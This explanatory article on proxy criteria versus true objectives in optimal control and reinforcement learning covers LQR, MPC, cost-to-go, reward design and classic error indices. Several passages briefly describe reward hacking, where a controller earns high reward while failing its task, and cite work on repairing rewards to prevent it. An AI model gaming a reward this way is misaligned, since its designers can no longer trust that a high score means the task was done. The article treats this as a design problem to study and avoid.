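# True objectives and proxy criteria in robot control and optimal control

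## What is the difference between a controller's real goal and the criterion it optimises?

A controller is a device or program that steers a machine by turning measurements into commands. Thermostats, autopilots and the software that runs a chemical plant are controllers. In optimal control, a branch of engineering mathematics, an engineer designs a controller by writing a formula that scores behaviour and then computing the commands that score best. The field took its modern form in the 1950s, mainly through the work of Lev Pontryagin and Richard Bellman.

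A controller's true objective is what the people who commission it want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it or write it down. The proxy criterion is the quantity the controller optimises instead, and it rarely captures the whole objective. For example, a delivery company wants parcels to arrive cheaply and in one piece, while the controller in its vehicle may be minimising the distance from a line on a map. Where the true objective and the proxy criterion differ, the machine's behaviour follows the proxy criterion.

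### States, commands and costs

The state is the list of numbers that describes a machine at one instant, such as the position and velocity of a cart on a track. The command is what the controller can set, such as the force from the motor. The dynamics are the law that determines how the state changes next, given the current state and command. A constraint is a limit that no acceptable solution may break, such as the motor's maximum force or the position of a wall. Feedback means computing each command from the latest measured state instead of playing back a list of commands fixed in advance, so a push from outside changes the next command.

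Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes from Yonsei University, gives the standard cost for a task that starts at time $t_0$ and ends at $t_f$. With the state written $x$ and the command $u$, it is

$$J = \Phi\big(x(t_f)\big) + \int_{t_0}^{t_f} \ell\big(x(t), u(t)\big)\,dt .$$

The running cost $\ell$ accumulates throughout the motion, and the terminal cost $\Phi$ scores the final state. A common running cost for robots adds the squared distance from a desired state to the squared command, with weights that set their relative importance. Lee warns against overinterpreting such terms. Squared torque is a smooth measure of effort, but it equals electrical energy only if the motor behaves that way. A penalty for coming near an obstacle discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out. Similarly, a terminal cost encourages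 arrival, but only a constraint would enforce it.

The choice of criterion shapes behaviour even when the machine and the destination stay the same. Suppose a cart must travel 100 m on the flat, from rest to rest, and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s². If the engineer minimises travel time, the best command is full acceleration for 10 seconds and then full braking for another 10, with a peak speed of 10 m/s. If the engineer instead fixes the trip at 30 seconds and minimises the total squared acceleration, the best command decreases linearly from about 0.67 m/s² of acceleration to 0.67 m/s² of braking. Each command is optimal under its own criterion, and an engineer can't choose between them on mathematical grounds without first deciding what the trip is for.

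### Three ways of finding the commands

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) covers the case where the dynamics are linear and the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands. The optimal command is proportional to the state, $u = -Kx$, and for a task with no fixed end time the engineer can compute the gain $K$ once, in advance. In the simplest system, where the command is just the rate of change of the state, a weight $q$ on the squared state and $r$ on the squared command give $u = -\sqrt{q/r}\,x$. Raising $q$ makes the correction stronger, but multiplying both weights by ten has no effect because only their ratio matters. The formula doesn't account for limits on the command, so it stops being exactly optimal once a motor reaches its maximum.

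Model predictive control (MPC) deals with limits by optimising while the machine runs. At each step the controller estimates the current state, optimises a short future plan subject to the constraints, applies the plan's first command and then plans again from fresh measurements. A plan that covers only the next tenth of a second can miss a problem until it is too late. A cart moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs half a second and 0.25 m to stop, so in Lee's braking example replanning cannot help once only 0.15 m remains. Engineers often add a terminal cost to account for what happens after the plan ends, but this cost is itself a guess about the future.

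Reinforcement learning (RL) does most of its computation before the machine is put to use. A training program tries commands, usually in simulation, collects a reward at each step and adjusts the policy (the rule that turns observations into commands) to collect more. The reward can be a cost with its sign reversed. Lee describes a robot that approaches a docking station and receives a reward equal to minus a weighted sum of squared position error, squared velocity and squared acceleration, which is much the same formula an LQR designer would write. But RL can work without equations for the dynamics, and its reward can be any number a program can compute. Designers often discount later rewards, and the discount is part of the criterion, since a heavier discount favours a more short-sighted policy.

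### Planning and tracking

Complicated machines commonly separate planning from tracking, and few solve their whole task in one optimisation. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) illustrates this separation with the scheme in the Apollo mission documents. Guidance computes a desired trajectory to the goal, navigation estimates the craft's state from its sensors, and control drives the actuators so that the craft follows the trajectory and stays stable. Guidance plans far ahead and can run slowly, while control must run fast and therefore uses simple laws such as LQR. Guidance passes a reference trajectory down to control, and control passes back the tracking error. A reference trajectory is a planned sequence of states with times attached (without the times it is a path).

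An LQR tracking controller applies $u = u_r - K(x - x_r)$, where $x_r$ is the planned state at that moment and $u_r$ is the command that would produce it under ideal conditions. Its cost function contains only squared deviations from $x_r$ and $u_r$. Fuel, time and profit affect the controller only through the plan. If the wind shifts and another route would now save fuel or time, the controller keeps returning the aircraft to the old route until the planner issues a new one.

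Plans usually come from a simplified model. In the worked example of *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024), the planning layer treats the robot as a point that moves exactly as commanded and leaves the full nonlinear dynamics to the layer below. This makes planning fast enough to be useful, but the planner cannot account for costs that its model omits.

This loss can be avoided. *A Data-Driven Approach to Synthesizing Dynamics-Aware Trajectories for Underactuated Robotic Systems* (2023) starts from a single optimal control problem, adds a second copy of the state trajectory and requires the two copies to be equal. Relaxing that requirement into a penalty splits the problem in two. An outer optimisation chooses the plan, and an inner one chooses commands that keep the machine close to it. The inner problem's cost then measures how well the machine can follow any given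 plan. *Augmented Lagrangian Methods as Layered Control Architectures* (2023) adds such a penalty to the planner. The typical design has no such term and generates a roughly feasible reference, then stabilises the machine around it.

### From what people want to what sensors measure

Tracking error is one stage in a longer chain. People want something, such as a factory that wants a cart to carry parts across a yard. Someone states a task objective, an engineer turns it into a criterion, and the controller evaluates the criterion from measured signals.

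Most of the factory's requirements go unstated. The parts should arrive before the assembly line needs them, nothing should break, and nobody should have to jump out of the way. The stated objective may be no more than "reach the assembly hall on as little energy as possible". It leaves out whatever its author took for granted, and better optimisation later will not correct the omission. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave an early warning that a machine that learns from a war game may win on points and sacrifice the country if the rules for winning differ from what the country really wants. His peacetime example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

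The engineer then has to turn the stated objective into a formula. Without a good model of the cart's battery and motor, they may use path length or squared torque as a substitute for energy. For RL, Lee advises starting from the task and expressing it in measurable terms. For a walking robot, these include how closely it follows the commanded velocity, weighed against energy use, slipping feet and unsafe body motion. Each term creates an incentive, so a wrong sign or an overlooked type of failure can let the controller earn a high reward while failing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

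An omission from the cost can be just as damaging in LQR, which involves no learning. One of Lee's examples has two states, one of which grows exponentially if left uncontrolled, and a cost that puts no weight on that state. If only that state starts away from zero, the optimal command is to do nothing, because the cost then stays at zero even as the state grows without bound.

The last source of error is measurement, because a criterion depends on the state and sensors seldom report all of it. A robot may measure its joint angles but have to infer its joint velocities, and a cart that counts wheel turns will misjudge its position if a wheel slips. An estimator estimates the full state by correcting a model's prediction with each new measurement, and the controller works from that estimate. Lee notes that an error in estimated velocity can make an MPC controller underestimate its stopping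 distance. The controller may then compute a low cost when the same formula, applied to the machine's true motion, would give a high one.

### A short path and a cheap path

A loss along the chain does harm only if it changes which behaviour ranks best. For example, suppose the cart has a mass of 50 kg and a rolling coefficient of 0.02, so the drive must push with 0.02 × 50 × 9.81 = 9.81 N to hold a steady speed on level ground. Two routes lead to the assembly hall. One is 100 m long and crosses a hump, climbing for 50 m to a height of 2 m and then descending for 50 m. The other goes round the hump and covers 120 m on the flat. The drive recovers no energy when braking, and the cart moves slowly enough that the energy needed to get it rolling is negligible.

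On the flat route the drive supplies 9.81 N over 120 m, or about 1,177 J. On the climb it supplies about 491 J against rolling resistance and 981 J to lift the cart 2 m, about 1,472 J in total. On the descent, gravity pulls the cart along the slope with roughly twice the force of the rolling resistance, so the drive supplies nothing and the brakes turn the surplus into heat. The route over the hump is therefore 20 m shorter but takes 25% more energy.

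A running cost equal to speed adds up to path length, and minimising path length gives the route over the hump. A running cost equal to the power the drive delivers adds up to energy, and minimising energy gives the route around the hump.

Path length is still a reasonable criterion. On a level yard, energy is length multiplied by a constant, so the shortest path also uses the least energy. Even with a hump in the way, minimising length picks the right route as long as the crest is lower than 1.4 m, the height at which the two routes use equal energy. It would also pick the right route with the 2 m hump if the drive could recover all the braking energy and the factory wanted to minimise net energy use, which would then fall to 981 J. With the cart as described, though, a planner that minimises length sends it over the hump and wastes nearly 300 J on every trip. A tracking controller can then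 follow that path to the millimetre, but its own criterion does not measure the wasted energy.

### Dropping, replacing and optimising harder

Three different things can happen to a proxy criterion, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

Dropping a proxy means deleting its term from the formula and optimising what remains. The factory might stop requiring the cart to be at set points at set times, and keep only a deadline for reaching the hall and a penalty on energy use. The cart can then take whatever path and speed best satisfy those two. This works only if the remaining terms still specify the task. If the factory also removed the deadline and the destination, the optimal behaviour would be to stand still, because that uses no energy.

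Replacing a proxy means using a criterion closer to the true objective, such as drive energy instead of path length. With this change, the cart goes round the hump. But the new criterion needs a height map and a rolling resistance coefficient, and either may be wrong. If the ground is soft and the true coefficient is 0.03, going over the hump takes about 1,717 J and the flat route takes about 1,766 J. An energy criterion that still assumes 0.02 picks the flat route, which uses more energy than the hump route that path length would have picked. Control engineers call this kind of error model mismatch.

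Optimising a proxy harder means improving the search while keeping the formula the same. Suppose the planner has been choosing between two surveyed routes, and a better algorithm lets it consider any line across the yard. It still minimises length, and it finds a 96 m path that climbs for 48 m to a crest 3 m high and then runs straight down the other side. This path is 4% shorter than the old one over the hump, but the drive supplies about 1,940 J, roughly a third more than before.

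## Why do engineers optimise something other than the real goal?

An engineer who knew about the hump could have made the factory's cart minimise energy instead of length. But engineers often know that their criterion differs from what the customer wants and keep it anyway, mostly for practical reasons. A bolder argument is that a controller can achieve more of the true objective by optimising a well-chosen proxy than by optimising the true objective directly.

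### What the controller can measure

A controller can only optimise a number that it can compute while the machine runs or during training. A factory's owners want the parts carried by a robot cart to arrive undamaged, but the cart has no sensor for a cracked casting. It has an accelerometer, so an engineer penalises jolts instead. Profit is measurable, but only after the accounts close at the end of the month. By then the cart has made thousands of trips, and nobody can tell how much each command contributed to the profit.

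Some objectives are hard to write down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's preferences are too complex to codify exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how designers write a proxy reward instead, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does and edit the reward to remove unwanted incentives. The paper proposes replacing some of this hand-editing with a method in which people compare pairs of trajectories and an algorithm corrects the reward only at steps that the proxy scored too highly.

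The difficulty of measuring the real goal explains fewer cases than one might expect. In *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) distinguish tracking problems, where the criterion usually stands in for something else, from economic problems, where the criterion is typically the physical quantity of interest, such as energy or money. A meter can measure the energy a battery delivers, so if an engineer still gives a battery-powered cart a tracking criterion, there must be a reason other than difficulty of measurement.

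### What a solver can handle

Many fast solvers improve a plan by following the slope of a criterion, so they need a criterion that changes when the plan changes slightly. Suppose a drone must fly through a gate, and its planned path misses the centre by 3 m. A criterion that scores 1 for passing through and 0 for missing stays at 0 if the path moves 10 cm closer, whereas the squared distance from the centre falls from 9 to 8.41 m². Engineers therefore minimise the squared distance, although the real goal is only to get the drone through the gate.

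Even when the cost is smooth, a solver can miss the best solution. A path may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and each route may be better than every small variation on it. A solver that follows the slope of the cost then settles on whichever side it started from, even if the other side is better. A convex cost is shaped like a single bowl, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If the model and constraints are linear, a solver can often minimise a convex quadratic cost in milliseconds, whereas a time-optimal plan for a racing drone can take hours to compute.

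Song and Scaramuzza (2024) argue in *Agile Robotics* that optimal control has to split a task into planning and control because it needs a smooth, differentiable cost, and that this split limits the behaviour a controller can produce. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a cost, and they attribute its advantage in drone racing mainly to its ability to optimise a task-level objective.

### What happens after the plan ends

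A motor heats up over minutes, while an MPC plan may cover one second, so a penalty on overheating does not affect the plan until the motor is nearly too hot. A penalty on squared torque affects the plan immediately.

Discounting creates a similar difficulty in RL. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value, and at 100 commands a second, 500 steps last only five seconds. Sparse rewards cause another problem at the start of training, when the policy acts almost at random. If the only reward is for reaching a distant goal, a trial that never gets there provides no evidence about which commands were better than others. A dense reward for progress provides that evidence.

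### Interfaces and proofs

A reference trajectory is useful to people as well as to the controller. An engineer can draw it on a map and check it for collisions before the machine moves. After an accident, the tracking error helps to show whether the planner or the tracking controller failed. If the cart hit a post while 2 cm from its reference, the plan was probably wrong, and if it was half a metre away, the tracking controller is more likely at fault. Two teams can also build and test the modules separately, provided they agree on what data the modules exchange.

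In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) separate an MPC planner from a tracking controller on a humanoid robot. They warn that this separation can amplify systematic mismatches between what the planner predicts and what the tracker delivers, and that it makes performance sensitive to the choice of cost, particularly when the planner looks only a short way ahead.

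Tracking costs also simplify proofs of stability. They are zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so if an engineer can show that the optimal remaining cost shrinks towards zero, the machine must approach the target. Anand and colleagues point out that an economic criterion, by contrast, may have no lower bound. They add that in tracking problems stability and satisfying constraints often matter more than optimality, so an engineer may sensibly give up some performance to be able to prove stability.

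### Cost-to-go as the ideal proxy

Each of these reasons treats the proxy as a concession. The case for proxies becomes stronger once the optimiser itself has limits, as every real one does. It rests on a quantity from Bellman's work called the optimal cost-to-go, or value function. Write $s$ for the state, $a$ for the command, $L(s,a)$ for the cost of one step, $s_+$ for the next state and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. The optimal cost-to-go $V^*(s)$ is the lowest total cost that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and it satisfies

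$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big\{ L(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_+)\big] \Big\}.$$

The expression in braces, usually written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the cost of giving command $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. If a designer knew $V^*$, a controller that minimised this expression at every step would be optimal despite looking only one step ahead, because $V^*$ accounts for everything that follows. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) explains that $V^*$ is therefore the ideal terminal cost for MPC. It makes a plan of one or more steps match the optimal infinite-horizon policy, as long as no constraints apply beyond the end of the plan.

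Computing $V^*$ exactly usually means solving the problem in advance for every state. A table for a machine with 12 state variables, each divided into 100 values, would need $10^{24}$ entries. Designers therefore approximate $V^*$, and many familiar proxies, such as distance to the goal, can be understood as rough estimates of cost-to-go.

### A corridor and a U-shaped wall

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor divided into cells, with its goal five cells to the right. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or stand still, and it receives a penalty of 1 for each step until it reaches the goal. The true objective is to arrive in as few steps as possible. The planner works like model predictive control (MPC) and compares every plan two steps long.

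The planner fails when the true objective is its only criterion. No two-step plan reaches the goal, so every plan has a cost of 2, including standing still and walking away. The planner has to choose arbitrarily, and the robot may wander for a long time before it happens to come within two cells of the goal.

If the robot also adds the distance left at the end of each plan to the plan's cost, two steps to the right score 2 + 3 = 5, standing still scores 2 + 5 = 7, and two steps to the left score 2 + 7 = 9. The robot moves right, the same comparison holds at the next cell, and it reaches the goal in five steps. The proxy works perfectly here because, in an empty corridor, the distance to the goal equals the optimal cost-to-go.

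If we remove the corridor's side walls, the robot can also move between rows. We then put a U-shaped wall in its way, with the open end facing the robot. The closed end blocks the third cell along the robot's row, and the arms run back along the rows above and below as far as the first cell. The planner still counts distance to the goal as if there were no wall, so it sends the robot two cells into the U, where the goal is three cells away on the other side. Standing still there for two steps scores 2 + 3 = 5, which is lower than the 2 + 5 = 7 for backing out to the mouth, so the robot never leaves.

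The quickest way out of the U and round to the goal takes 11 steps. A planner using distance would have to search nine steps ahead before any plan that left the U scored better than standing still. A planner using the true cost-to-go would never have entered the U, and from the closed end it would need to search only one step ahead to leave. The cell at the closed end has a cost-to-go of 11 and the cell behind it has 10, so stepping back scores 1 + 10 = 11, against 1 + 11 = 12 for standing still.

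The example suggests that engineers can remedy a bad proxy by searching further ahead or by estimating cost-to-go better. The two remedies work together. According to *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, a few steps of lookahead correct much of the error in an imperfect terminal cost, and the remaining error falls sharply as the plan gets longer.

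A better terminal cost can greatly reduce tracking error. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) compares MPC controllers that use a learned terminal cost with a baseline whose terminal cost is zero, keeping the model, plan length, constraints and disturbances the same. The learned cost reduced the sum of squared tracking errors by 77% to 86% across five runs. Engineers commonly use at least a rough quadratic terminal cost rather than zero, so this result is better evidence of how much a short plan can miss than of the improvement over ordinary practice.

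### The optimal reward problem

In the corridor, the designer knew what the planner was missing. A group of researchers asked the question more generally: given a particular learning program with particular limits, which reward should its designer choose? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first set out the idea, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), developed it into a formal problem,

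$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, and $h$ is the full history that results when the program learns from reward $r$ in one of the environments where it must work. $F$ scores that history by the designer's true objective. Since $\mathcal{R}$ includes the true objective, the optimal reward can never do worse than the true objective, but experiments are needed to show whether it does better.

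One experiment simulates a bird looking for worms on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can detect a worm only by standing on it. The program that controls the bird builds a model by counting what followed each action, then computes the best policy for that model. The true objective is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

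Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of two terms. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so it favours actions the bird has not tried recently. Singh and colleagues searched over the weights and averaged the results over 200 simulated environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
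|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that acted at random. The program treats its observations as a complete description of the world, so after one meal its model predicts food in places where the bird has already eaten, and the bird gets stuck. The novelty term doesn't correct the model, but it keeps the bird moving from corridor to corridor, so the bird still behaves sensibly.

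Singh and colleagues argue that the guarantee that makes shaping rewards a safe way to guide RL is of little use here. Shaping rewards are extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal. Under the bird's faulty model, the policy that looks optimal is the one that gets stuck, and a shaping reward would preserve it.

How much a substitute reward helps depends on the program's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They let the bird locate the worm from anywhere but restricted how many steps ahead its program could plan. With no planning at all, the choice of reward made no difference. With eight or more steps, enough to reach any worm on the grid, no other reward could improve on the true objective. Between those extremes the best reward helped a great deal, and in some cases the bird did at least as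 well with it as with the true objective and two more steps of planning.

Sorg and colleagues also tested the hidden-worm task with a program that remembers where it has already looked. It ate 0.115 worms per step, against 0.075 for the bird with the best reward, so the reward compensated only partly for the missing memory. They conjecture that an optimiser without limits gains nothing from a substitute reward. If so, engineers should revisit their proxies whenever they upgrade the optimiser, since a reward tuned for a two-step planner may not suit an eight-step one.

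These experiments also depend on measuring the true objective for every candidate reward, which many real tasks do not allow. Singh and colleagues could count worms, and they ran the simulation again for each candidate. In another experiment in the same work, they evaluated 54,000 reward functions. The optimal reward problem therefore supports using a proxy to guide a controller, but somebody still has to measure the true objective to choose the proxy.

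Later work makes the search less wasteful. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the reward by gradient ascent while the agent operates. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) fits the reward to the learner's current policy. In one of its examples, the learner starts by choosing actions at random, and the designer penalises one very poor action and gives every other action the maximum reward. Once the learner stops choosing that action, the designer also penalises the next very poor one. The early reward misstates the goal, because it scores mediocre actions as highly as the best one, but it suits what the learner has to learn next.

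### The right cost for a wrong model

MPC also suffers from model mismatch, and the obvious remedy is a better model. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a designer can instead keep the wrong model and alter the cost. Let $\hat s_+$ be the next state that the model predicts. Their altered cost for one step is

$$\hat L(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat s_+)\big],$$

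where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ belong to the real system, and the terminal cost is $V^*$.

The proof starts with a one-step plan, for which the controller minimises $\hat L(s,a)$ plus the discounted terminal cost $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(\hat s_+)]$. The two terms containing $\hat s_+$ cancel and leave $Q^*(s,a)$, which the optimal command minimises. In a longer plan, each further step adds the discounted value of $Q^* - V^*$ at a predicted state. That difference is never negative, and it is zero when the command is optimal. The optimal policy for the real system therefore minimises the whole sum, however wrong the predicted states are.

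In a small example adapted from Gros and Zanon, the real system is $s_+ = s + a$, with a cost of $s^2 + 2a^2$ per step and no discount. The optimal command is $a = -0.5s$, and the total cost from state $s$ is $2s^2$. Suppose the engineer's model is $\hat s_+ = 1.2s + a$. Minimising the true cost with this model gives roughly $a = -0.68s$, for a total cost of about $2.15s^2$ on the real system. The altered cost is $0.12s^2 - 0.8sa + 2a^2$, which would be hard to guess from the task. Minimising it with the same wrong model gives exactly the optimal command, $a = -0.5s$.

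The theorem requires the expected value of $V^*$ to stay finite along the states that the model predicts under the optimal policy. To plan indefinitely without a terminal cost, the discounted value of $V^*$ at those states must also shrink to zero, so the optimal policy must, roughly, stabilise the model as well as the machine. Gros and Zanon show that this second requirement can fail with the model $\hat s_+ = 2s + a$. Under $a = -0.5s$ the predicted state grows by half at every step, and the standard LQR calculation returns $a = -\tfrac{4}{3}s$ instead. On the real system that command has a cost of about $5.1s^2$, more than twice the optimum.

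Computing the altered cost is also circular, because it contains $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the real system, and an engineer who knew those would hardly need MPC. Gros and Zanon acknowledge that in most non-trivial practical cases no setting of a controller's parameters reproduces the altered cost exactly. They give the controller an adjustable cost, adjustable constraints and, optionally, an adjustable model, and use RL to tune them from experience.

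In a simulation of an industrial evaporator with an economic cost and a minimum product concentration, a controller tuned by reinforcement learning (RL) reduced the cost by about 7% compared with one that engineers would design from the nominal model. It did so by keeping the concentration further above the minimum, so that random disturbances caused fewer violations. When the simulated plant matched the model exactly, RL left the parameters almost unchanged. From a naive starting point, however, the parameters had not converged after 100,000 samples.

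Recent work applies the idea to machines that are harder to control. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) modifies the step and terminal costs for industrial processes without first identifying the model's error precisely. Cai and colleagues avoid solving the MPC problem repeatedly during training. They record how a simulated humanoid moves, run a simplified model along the recorded commands and adjust the cost until the model's total matches the long-run cost that the robot actually incurred. The robot walked better and handled disturbances better than it did with hand-tuned costs. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) instead keeps an ordinary quadratic cost and analyses stability and lost performance when the model is wrong.

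A designer can also keep the cost unchanged and choose a model to suit it. Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, prove that a wrong model still yields the optimal policy if its error in predicting the expected cost-to-go of the next state is the same for every state and command. Such a model need not be the one that fits the data best.

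A tracking criterion tolerates modelling errors that could spoil a controller optimising money directly. In *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, Anand and colleagues give the example of a battery that buys energy at twice the price it sells for, while random local demand pushes its charge up or down. A model that accurately predicts the average next charge still leads to a policy far from the optimal one. This is because the profitable behaviour runs the battery close to empty, where a small random drop incurs a heavy penalty that the average does not reflect. They find that the same kind of model can be nearly optimal for a smooth tracking problem in which the machine stays close to its target.

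## How are proxy criteria chosen and tuned?

Gros and Zanon derived their criterion from a theorem, but most engineers pick one of a few familiar formulas, set its weights, watch what the machine does and adjust the weights. Control theorists have tried since the 1950s to make this process less arbitrary, with mixed success.

### Adding up the error

The early work concerned servomechanisms, feedback devices that make an output such as the angle of an aircraft's rudder follow a command. In the usual test, called a step, the operator suddenly changes the commanded angle, and the error $e(t)$ between command and output dies away over the next few seconds. Designers wanted the error to vanish quickly without the output overshooting. These goals conflict, so a designer who wants a single best setting needs one number that combines them.

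For the simplest interesting case, a second-order system such as a mass on a spring with friction, the damping ratio $\zeta$ determines the shape of the response. At zero the output oscillates forever. At 1 it rises to the target without overshooting, and in between it reaches the target sooner but goes past it. Graham and Lathrop (1953), in *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, a US Air Force report, compared eight integrals of the error by working out which damping ratio minimised each one. Five of them gave these results:

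| Quantity integrated over time | Damping ratio at the minimum |
|---|---|
| Error | 0 |
| Error multiplied by time | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.5 |
| Absolute error | about 0.7 |
| Absolute error multiplied by time | about 0.7 |

The first two criteria fail because an overshoot counts as negative error and cancels the positive error before it. In suitable time units, the plain integral of the error equals $2\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, so minimizing it selects a servomechanism with no damping, which never settles.

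Squaring the error removes the cancellation. The integral becomes $\zeta + 1/(4\zeta)$, which has its minimum of 1 at $\zeta = 0.5$. Raising $\zeta$ to 0.7 increases the integral only to 1.06 but cuts the overshoot from 16% of the step to under 5%, so a designer can hardly distinguish the two machines by integrated squared error alone. Multiplying the absolute error by time helps because it gives little weight to error just after the step, which is unavoidable since no real output can jump, and penalises error that lingers.

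Graham and Lathrop recommended the time-weighted absolute error (ITAE), which engineers still use. They checked each index against the damping ratio of about 0.7 that engineers already considered best. They set aside three promising but more complicated indices because an analog computer could not evaluate them easily. For one class of systems, the ITAE kept falling as the damping rose, so they chose a damping ratio of 1.6, beyond which further increases made a negligible difference. They called the criterion arbitrary and described the good behaviour it produced as "a fortunate phenomenon of engineering science".

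So the index was fitted to engineers' preferences in a case where they could judge the response by eye. They could then use it to apply the same preferences to systems with more adjustable coefficients, where trial and error is laborious. For third-order systems, minimising the squared or absolute error no longer gave a sensible setting, but the time-weighted index still had a clear minimum, with a fast response and little overshoot. Graham and Lathrop tabulated the best coefficients up to the eighth order, so designers could copy them without doing any optimisation.

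### Setting the weights

None of the eight integrals includes the command, so on paper a designer can always reduce the error by using a larger command. But a real motor has limits. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) therefore also penalizes the squared command, and the designer has to decide how much a unit of command matters compared with a unit of error.

A short calculation shows where the gain $\sqrt{q/r}$ comes from in the simplest system, $\dot x = u$. Let the cost be the integral of $qx^2 + ru^2$, and try the law $u = -kx$ with a positive gain $k$. The state then decays as $x_0 e^{-kt}$, and the total cost is

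$$J(k) = \int_0^\infty (q + rk^2)\,x_0^2 e^{-2kt}\,dt = \frac{x_0^2}{2}\left(\frac{q}{k} + rk\right).$$

The first term falls as the gain rises, and the second grows. They balance at $k = \sqrt{q/r}$, where the cost is $\sqrt{qr}\,x_0^2$.

This finds the best proportional law, but some other kind of command might do better still. Hespanha, in *Linear Quadratic Regulation (LQR)*, a textbook chapter, rules that out for linear systems in general by completing the square. In the scalar case, with $k = \sqrt{q/r}$,

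$$qx^2 + ru^2 = r(u + kx)^2 - \frac{d}{dt}\big(rk\,x^2\big).$$

For any command that brings the state to zero, the last term integrates to $rk\,x_0^2$, which depends only on where the system started. The designer can influence only the squared term, and $u = -kx$ makes it zero at every instant.

The designer has to choose the weights from which the gain is computed. A common starting point is Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to 1 divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. Suppose a cart should stay within 0.1 m of its target and its speed command should not exceed 0.5 m/s. Then $q = 1/0.1^2 = 100$ and $r = 1/0.5^2 = 4$, and the gain is $\sqrt{100/4} = 5$ per second. With this gain, the speed command reaches its 0.5 m/s limit when the error reaches its 0.1 m limit.

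Bryson's rule also keeps the choice of units from affecting the gain, because it measures each term against its own limit. Without the rule, a designer who sets both weights to 1 gets a gain of 1 per second with position in metres. With position in centimetres and speed still in metres per second, the same weights are equivalent to $q = 10{,}000$ in metres, and the gain rises to 100 per second, even though the designer wants the same behaviour from the cart.

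The rule doesn't enforce those limits, though. If the cart is pushed 0.3 m off target, the control law commands 1.5 m/s. With several states, the gains also no longer follow so simply from the acceptable values. Hespanha says the rule usually gives good results but is often only the start of a trial-and-error procedure, in which the designer simulates the machine and changes a weight to correct something unsatisfactory. He even treats the choice of which outputs to keep small as a design parameter. On this view, the designer adjusts $q$ and $r$ to shape the response, and there is no reason to expect them to express what a customer would pay to avoid an error.

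### Optimal for what?

In the scalar example, any positive gain $k$, even a guessed one, is optimal if $q/r$ is set to $k^2$. A gain of 5 is optimal when $q/r$ is 25, and a gain of 50 is optimal when it is 2,500. Calling the controller optimal therefore means only that it pushes the state towards zero.

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, turned this into a research question, the inverse problem of optimal control: given a control law, find every performance index for which it is optimal. He gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one command, a fixed linear law, measurable states and quadratic costs with constant weights. (Inferring a cost from observed behaviour grew into a field of its own.)

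With two states, optimality starts to exclude something. Let the command be the cart's acceleration, and let the law be $u = -k_1x - k_2v$, where $v$ is velocity. For a cost of $q_1x^2 + q_2v^2 + u^2$, the LQR equations give

$$k_1 = \sqrt{q_1}, \qquad k_2 = \sqrt{q_2 + 2k_1}.$$

Solving for the velocity weight gives $q_2 = k_2^2 - 2k_1$. If $k_2^2$ is smaller than $2k_1$, this weight is negative, so moving faster would lower the cost. With non-negative weights, a law can be optimal only if its damping ratio, $k_2/(2\sqrt{k_1})$, is at least about 0.71. The damping ratio that minimises the integrated squared error is 0.5, so no choice of non-negative weights in this cost would produce it.

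Hespanha derives a general version of this restriction, an inequality named after Kalman that LQR laws satisfy when the cost contains no product of state and command. For a machine with a single command, the inequality implies that feedback never amplifies a disturbance entering alongside the command, at any frequency, and that the loop stays stable if the motor turns out to be half as strong as the designer assumed, or many times stronger. An engineer who knows that such a law is optimal therefore knows something about its robustness, and this has little to do with the particular weights.

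That information is lost once the designer allows products of state and command in the cost. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with nondynamic feedback, meaning a command computed directly from the current state, is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For example, the cost $(u + kx)^2$ is never negative, so the law $u = -kx$, which makes it zero, is optimal. This holds even for negative $k$, when the controller may drive the cart away from its target ever faster.

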